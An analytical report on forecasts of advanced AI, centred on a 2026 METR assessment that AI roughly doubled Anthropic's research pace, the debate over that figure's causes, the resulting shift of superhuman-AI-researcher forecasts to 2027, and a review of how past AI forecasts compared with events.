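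Halstead, however, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Both results could be right if AI learns judgement mainly where it gets clear feedback. In that case, an AC could arrive on schedule while people still chose many of the experiments, and a limited supply of chips could hold the research speed-up to about twofold, near the bottom of the forecast range.

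## The 2026 measurement of AI research speed at Anthropic and the forecasts it changed

On 5 November 2026 METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's own records to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration at the time came from AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) into 2027.

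According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, together working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR didn't ask to try itself.

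Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Partway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders can examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but they mostly have to trust METR about the cause.

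### The trend in Anthropic's capability index

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To build this kind of index, analysts give each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best predict how every model does on every benchmark. They can then compare models tested on different benchmarks and express progress in points per year.

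In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

The 95 percent interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the analysts' choice of models and their assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Suppose a company's models master one benchmark in 2024, a harder one in 2025 and a harder one still in 2026. If the benchmarks sit at 100, 110 and 120 on the scale, progress is steady, but if the last one sits at 130, the rate of progress doubled in the final year. METR tried several such assumptions and got ratios from 1.1, which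 is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR placed them on the same timeline as the public models by dating each one to when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newer internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, could explain the public models alone, with no other change in pace. The internal models are evidence against that explanation, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well.

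When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in November, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it. This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late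 2025.

METR's overall estimate of a factor of about two also draws on the evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August it had said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible.

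### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR's guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration refers to the pace in October 2026, not the whole year. METR published no calculation behind the figure. It confidently ruled out one other cause, faster growth in the computing power used for training, and then weighed what employees told it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

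Staff who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The rest of METR's reasoning is redacted.

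Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help researchers would need for AI to double the overall pace. (She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.) Her calculation has three steps:

- Capabilities depend on both training compute and better software. If training compute stays on its old trend, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
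- If labour and experiment compute matter equally to software research, and compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for some doubt about the first step, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times for software and gets 4 to 9 times for labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Sustaining the new pace for several months takes still more labour, so she guesses that the uplift needed by now is around 10.

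A labour uplift of 10 means that AI helps as much as giving every researcher ten days of working time each day. This is a much greater gain than a tenfold increase in staff, because people working in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another. The result is close to the 12 that staff reported, and Cotra found the two figures surprisingly consistent. But the result depends on compute for experiments having stayed on trend, and METR did not publish evidence that it had.

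### From the measurement to a 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project wanted to isolate AI's contribution to the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use this figure, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model, based on Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had also forecast a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

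Each run of the AI Futures Model draws the uncertain inputs at random. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs in which AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 and looked at when those runs reached SAR. Of 1,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 40 would remain, and their inputs differ systematically from those of the other runs. In the typical remaining run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

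The median date for SAR in the filtered runs was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs grew more slowly than most runs that reach 1.7 by November. The group compared the result with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
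| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because nearly all of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. Two also use, or can use, employees' reports of how much AI increases their own productivity.

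Filtering also treats the measurement as more exact than it is. METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3, of which AI's share would be smaller still. A forecaster who trusts the model should keep some of the slower runs, weighted by how likely each would be to produce METR's result. Here is an example with invented numbers, apart from the 4 percent:

| AI-driven speed-up | Probability before METR's result | Chance of METR's result if true | Probability afterwards |
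| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1.2 | 70% | 10% | 42% |
| About 1.4 | 26% | 30% | 46% |
| 1.7 or more | 4% | 50% | 12% |

In this example METR's result triples the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more, but only to 12 percent. The February date describes only the runs with a speed-up that large. The authors can fairly answer that they never fully trusted the model, and that a surprise this big is partly evidence that it was wrong. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Still, once a model has failed, the few runs that happen to match the latest observation are an unreliable guide to what happens next.

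The authors gave the filtered runs only partial weight in their final forecasts. They all now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

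Davidson's takeoff model supplied much of the AI Futures Model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI was better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

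### Who paid for the experiments?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided he had accepted them too readily. His main objection, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute without ruling out faster growth in experiment compute. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, the company has a good reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas instead of keeping experiment compute on its old trend.

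He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles experiment compute, research goes twice as fast, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the speedup. Applied to METR's figure, this method attributes 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 percent, of the acceleration to AI's labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also puts AI's share below half.

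The formula also shows what combinations could produce METR's estimate. Tadepalli's results imply that software supplies about two-thirds of overall progress and training compute the other third. With training compute on trend, the overall pace is then

1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the labour uplift and C is experiment compute relative to its trend. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so the real uplifts would have to be somewhat larger.

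| Labour uplift | Experiment compute relative to trend | Pace of overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| 4.7 | 1 | 1.90 |

A small labour uplift and twice the expected experiment compute give a ratio of about 1.4, which matches METR's ratio for all developers but is well below its 1.9 for Anthropic. With a labour uplift of 1.3, experiment compute would have to be about five times its trend to reach 1.9. If labour and compute both exceeded their trends by the same factor, 2.35 would be enough, which is half the uplift needed if AI caused all of the acceleration. So the acceleration could be real with a much smaller uplift from AI than Cotra's 10.

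A forecaster needs to know about the extra chips separately, even if they were worth using only because AI had made researchers more productive. Crediting AI with the chips' effect for that reason is a reasonable way to assign causes, and may be how METR reached its 80 percent. But AI labour can grow as fast as the models improve, whereas compute for experiments has to be bought or diverted from training or from serving paying customers. If chips get much harder to obtain, the next doubling of AI labour will speed up research less than the last one did.

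Davidson's update depends on the same unknown. He argues that extra labour has already made research about twice as fast without faster growth in compute, and that this refutes the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments will hold AI back. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, Anthropic avoided the bottleneck by buying more compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that could be because Anthropic expects to have enough chips.

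### Twelve times as fast, or 1.3?

Tadepalli also doubts that employees can judge their own uplift. With AI, he once reviewed METR's assessment in eight hours instead of the working week it would otherwise have taken him. That was a fivefold speed-up, but he knows the rest of his work hasn't sped up that much. Asking for a multiple may encourage large answers, since someone who says "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100 percent more productive".

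Tadepalli tests the reports by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In his earlier explainer, an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6 required a labour uplift of 7. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with that uplift should prefer losing either 91 percent of its experiment compute or 98 percent of its researchers to losing frontier AI. The second figure implies that quadrupling a team's staff is equivalent to doubling its speed, so an uplift of 7 is worth a 49-fold increase in staff. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

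Researchers would probably reject that trade, but they could do so and still be working seven times as fast. A formula that fits small changes in staff may fail badly when only 2 percent of the staff remain, because somebody still has to decide what the AI should work on.

OpenAI asked its own researchers about trades of a more ordinary size. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Converting these answers into a labour uplift gives:

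- From compute: (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) = 1.34
- From headcount: √(1/0.6) = 1.29

His figure of about 1.3 comes from this, and on its own it would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is slightly higher.

The question is better than an emoji poll because it makes people consider a trade-off. But it uses GPT-5.2 as the baseline, which OpenAI released in December 2025, after the acceleration at Anthropic had begun. The 1.3 is therefore the gain over an AI that was already useful, rather than over working without AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, the total uplift is nearly 2. With experiment compute scaled up to match, that would make progress more than 1.6 times as fast. The survey is good evidence against an uplift of 12 at OpenAI, but fairly weak evidence against a substantial speed-up.

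Other measures of labour uplift fall between the two. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026) put the figure into several economic models and found that they all implied a researcher uplift above 2, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. A labour uplift between 2 and 5 fits most of this evidence.

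### From automated research to general ability

Even if AI is about to automate AI research, TED-AI might not follow quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, while many people with later forecasts expect the delay to come after that research is automated, when AI has to master fields where data are hard to collect. A system could test thousands of changes to a training program overnight, but it would have to wait for business negotiations to finish to learn which ones succeed. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, and METR's evidence doesn't test that assumption. This objection doesn't affect the SAR forecast, but it is a strong reason to doubt the forecast of 35 to 65 percent for TED-AI.

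Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. By November its public models were competitive again with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, after being far behind six months earlier. Yet its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If better internal AI gave a company a decisive lead in research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

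The futurist Ramez Naam made a more general argument in September, before METR's assessment appeared. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. To illustrate, if each gain in capability led, through better AI researchers, to a further gain 10 to 20 percent as large, the gains would shrink at every round. An initial gain of 1 would add up to between 1/(1 − 0.1) and 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.11 to 1.25 in total. For the process to continue without outside help, each gain would have to produce another at least as large.

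Naam argues that progress keeps getting harder and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's result weakens that last point but doesn't refute it, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can double its pace even if the feedback effect is too weak to sustain itself.

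Davidson replies to arguments like this that a sceptic can't dismiss every link in the chain. If progress is faster, then either better AI has added a lot of research labour, or a given amount of research now produces more progress than before. Either would make the feedback stronger than he had thought. But extra experiment compute could also explain the faster progress, and it would not strengthen the feedback. Davidson considers compute bottlenecks plausible at a later stage and thinks an explosion "still could go either way".

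### Observations that would separate the explanations

The capability index should eventually distinguish continuing feedback from a single change of pace. If Anthropic just adopted a better training method in late 2025, AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year. Suppose instead that feedback doubles the rate over the next year, from 29 to 58. The two cases would look like this:

| | Rate stays at 29 | Rate climbs to 58 |
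| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain after 6 months | 14.5 points | 18 points |
| Gain after 12 months | 29 points | 43.5 points |

Six months may be too soon to tell the explanations apart. The difference would be under four points, and pairs of models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same system already differ by 1.6 or 1.7. A year should be enough, unless the models have solved so many of the benchmarks by then that the index stops working. OpenAI's models offer another test because they already had their reasoning speed-up in 2024. A second acceleration with no new training method to explain it would favour AI assistance as the cause.

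A record of Anthropic's experiment compute since 2024 would directly test Tadepalli's main objection. If compute stayed near its trend while progress doubled, AI labour must have caused most of the increase. If compute grew to two or three times the trend, that would support his objection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Those figures would help if they separated experiments from training and went back far enough to show the old trend.

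To measure labour uplift, a company could withhold its latest models from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare how much useful research each team finished. It could also repeat OpenAI's question with no AI as the alternative. Neither method would show whether automated research leads to general ability. Results from work with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as managing a long project for a client, would be more informative about that. If models improve at such work as fast as at coding, the step from SAR to TED-AI could be short.

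## How the forecasts compare with each other and with events

Forecast dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to well beyond 2100. The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made. The last column gives either a probability or the date by which the forecaster saw an even chance of the milestone.

| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Conditions or assumptions | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
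| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | None | 2022 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Loose HLMI | No major disruption of science | 2040 to 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Strict HLMI | No major disruption of science | 2061 |
| 2020 | Cotra | TAI | Computing power is the main obstacle | 2050 |
| 2021 | Davidson | AGI | Ignores what AI systems can do | 8% by 2036, 50% only after 2100 |
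| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AGI, in Bostrom's judgement | None | 20.5% by 2050 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | AGI, in Bostrom's judgement | None | 45.5% by 2050 |
| 2023 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Transformative AGI | None | 0.4% by 2043 |
| 2023 | The Direct Approach | TAI | Past trends continue | 2036 |
| Oct 2023 | Grace and colleagues' respondents | Strict HLMI | No major disruption of science | 2047 |
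| Oct 2023 | Grace and colleagues' respondents | FAOL | None | 2116 |
| Apr 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman AI | A single scenario | 2027 as the likeliest year, medians later |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, in the panel's judgement | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AGI, in the panel's judgement | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Aug 2026 | Three AI Futures Project authors | AC | Companies go as fast as they can | Nov 2027 to Jan 2030 |
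| Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | No deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

### Why the dates differ

Two of the dates fall after 2100, one because Davidson ignored what AI systems can do, and the other, 2116, because it is for FAOL, which researchers put 69 years after strict HLMI. The latest of the remaining dates, 2061, comes from a forecast made ten years ago. The earliest dates are for AC and SAR, which concern a single industry.

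Comparisons in which only one thing changes give a rough idea of what produces the rest of the spread.

| What changes | Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milestone | LEAP experts on eight-hour software tasks and on AGI | 20 years |
| Wording | Fixed-probability and fixed-year questions about HLMI, 2023 | 17 years |
| Who answers | LEAP superforecasters and experts on AGI | 3 years |
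| Who answers | LEAP experts and the public on eight-hour software tasks | 7 years |
| When they answer | Researchers on HLMI in 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
| Conditions | TED-AI with and without a deliberate slowdown | 7 to 9 months |
| Judgement | Three AI Futures Project authors on AC, August 2026 | 26 months |

These differences don't account for the full range of forecasts, because disagreements about the speed of progress matter more for distant milestones. If one forecaster expects progress at half the speed another does, their dates will differ by two years for a milestone the faster forecast puts two years away, and by twenty years for one it puts twenty years away.

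The three LEAP groups nearly agreed about the near future. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. They disagreed more about when the horizon would reach eight hours, answering 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. At face value, the experts expected the horizon to take about three years to double after 2026 and the public about seven, whereas recent doublings had taken roughly four months. All three groups expected the trend to slow, but they differed on how sharply.

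Experts and superforecasters also disagree about how likely AI progress is to accelerate suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which both groups estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

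The choice of statistic can matter more than the choice of group. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the medians of the four groups were at most ten years apart. For all respondents together, the mean (2081) was 41 years later than the median (2040), because some people named very distant years.

Forecasts also depend on when people make them. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that researchers' expected wait for HLMI had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, and by 2023 it was 24. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, recalls the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI always seems to be about thirty years away, which would mean that forecast dates move one year later every year. That observation fits narrower milestones better than HLMI. Of the 32 that Alexander compared, the median one moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

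Allowing for deliberate pacing makes little difference to the nearest forecasts. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, gave a 19 percent chance that such pacing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar combined the panel's estimates with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which made the median 7 to 9 months later. He assumed that a slowdown is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far off.

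The remaining differences between forecasts reflect real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In August, Lifland and colleagues shared a model, a definition and the evidence when they forecast the arrival of an AC, yet the dates by which they each gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving span forty years.

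The AI Futures Project and LEAP forecasts are much further apart, and their definitions can't explain the gap. TED-AI is a higher standard than LEAP's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's panel expects AGI around 2050. Other factors could explain part of the gap. The panel might take a few years to recognise AGI, it answered six months before METR's assessment appeared, and a deliberate slowdown could add most of a year. Even if these factors together account for seven years, about fifteen remain unexplained.

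Some of that gap may come from how people interpret benchmarks. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still give very different dates if one thinks high scores are weak evidence of general ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

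### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. His own forecasts were more bullish than most, but several were still too low.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
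| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He often predicted a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also did not appreciate that, on a logarithmic trend, going from 10 to 20 percent on a benchmark is the same size of step as going from 2 to 4 percent. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

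Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to eighteen months. The anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger grades more strictly. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample probably contains more extreme claims than leaders usually make.

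Some other forecasters did not underestimate progress either. Epoch AI scored 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, on their forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected strict HLMI by 2030.

| Quantity at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
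| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on another. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. So a year of benchmark results gave no reason to trust one set of HLMI dates over the other.

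### The mathematics forecast

The largest error was in forecasting when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing. In December 2024, the 1,580 AI researchers surveyed for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gave a date of 2054, 29 years away. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published its solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

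Hardly anyone else did better. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. By 2022 they expected this in 2037. Among the narrow milestones Alexander compared, this was the largest shift to an earlier date, but the 2037 forecast was still too late.

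The survey respondents' record on other milestones is mixed. Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 and found that respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and had predicted the exact year for high school history essays. The 2022 respondents did far worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived after, and eight of the nine arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10 percent chance of happening. ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Some milestones had already happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027.

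Alexander thinks respondents in both years gave about three years for things that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. In 2016 those estimates happened to be right.

The count of nine to none exaggerates the bias, because soon after a survey almost the only errors anyone can observe are milestones that arrived early. Still, if the respondents had been well calibrated, only about 3 of the 32 milestones should ever arrive before their 10 percent dates, and eight already had. But one new system was responsible for five of those eight, so they are closer to one big surprise than to eight independent ones.

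### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, which makes many predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Newer data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent by July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent.

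In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress runs at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
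| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the period in the last row was too early, because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. Allowing for this slowdown moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The overall figure of about 65 percent combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. Revenue grew faster than predicted. In September 2026 the largest AI company was supposed to have revenue of $38 billion a year, and Anthropic had about $65 billion. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent.

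They also judged in February that AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule. By November, METR's estimate put it five months ahead. If that estimate is right, this contribution, which matters most to the scenario, moved from behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months, and the overall percentage was little help in predicting this change.

### Older predictions

The field's first two decades suggest that forecasters expect advances too soon, although the past two years alone would suggest that they are too cautious. Muehlhauser traced many early predictions to their sources. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine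 in about 1994.

Nearly three in five of the computer scientists polled in 1972 also expected machines to reach adult human intelligence too early. About 27 percent expected it within 20 years and 32 percent in 20 to 50 years.

Some people are criticized unfairly for famous failed forecasts. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

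In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and older ones that had already failed. Most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived by 2012, so the study could show that the predictions were similar but not that experts are no more accurate than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof of that. Such collections may also draw on a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser examined one in which about 70 percent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people questioned by a single interviewer.

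He also found that researchers grew wary of bold forecasts after the disappointments of the early 1970s. That caution may have lasted long enough to help explain why recent surveys predicted progress would come later than it did.

### How far to move the survey dates

The recent misses are not independent of each other. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all rose partly because of the same advances in reasoning models, so someone who underestimated those advances would underestimate all of these measures. If the errors of five forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the five provide only as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent forecasts.

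The scored questions are also weighted toward work that a computer can check. Strict HLMI includes tasks such as folding laundry, which the 2016 respondents expected AI to do as well as people by about 2021, but AI still couldn't do so in 2023.

Forecasters who greatly underestimated AI's benchmark scores were more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. This deserves modest credit, because little change is normal and therefore easy to predict. The absence of large effects doesn't show that AI is less capable than its scores suggest, since companies may be slow to use it.

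Suppose we correct the 2023 survey's HLMI date, which implied a wait of 24 years, by assuming that researchers underestimated the speed of progress.

| Assumption | Even chance of strict HLMI |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 2047 |
| Half of the wait passes twice as fast | 2041 |
| All of it passes twice as fast | 2035 |
| All of it passes 17 times as fast, as in mathematics | Early 2025 |

The last row is already wrong, so the mathematics error can't apply to everything. The factor of two is a guess, but a reasonable one, since the measured errors range from *AI 2027*'s overestimate to the seventeenfold miss. On that basis, the record justifies moving the survey's median perhaps six to twelve years earlier. The correction should be larger for AGI that does only cognitive work, where most of the misses occurred, and smaller or zero for forecasts by people who already expected fast progress,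 such as Epoch AI's 421.

The record of past forecasts also supports giving a wider range of dates. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answers. For a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, and he found the same overconfidence on every question. A forecaster who widens a range centred on 2040 assigns more probability to both 2030 and 2070.

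None of these corrections moves the median for strict HLMI close to 2028. A forecast that early needs evidence that AI is already accelerating its own development and that this acceleration will extend to tasks that lack quick, checkable feedback.

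## How doubt about feasibility changes the weight of funding, competition and feedback

Some forecasters should revise their estimates much more than others on news that AI is speeding up its own development, that budgets are growing or that companies are racing. The difference depends largely on whether they think present methods can produce human-level AI at all.

Let p be the probability that present methods can, so that only scale is missing. With probability 1 − p, the field still needs a new idea, and money does little to hasten it. The forecast is then

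P(by year T) = p × P(by T, if present methods suffice) + (1 − p) × P(by T, if they don't)

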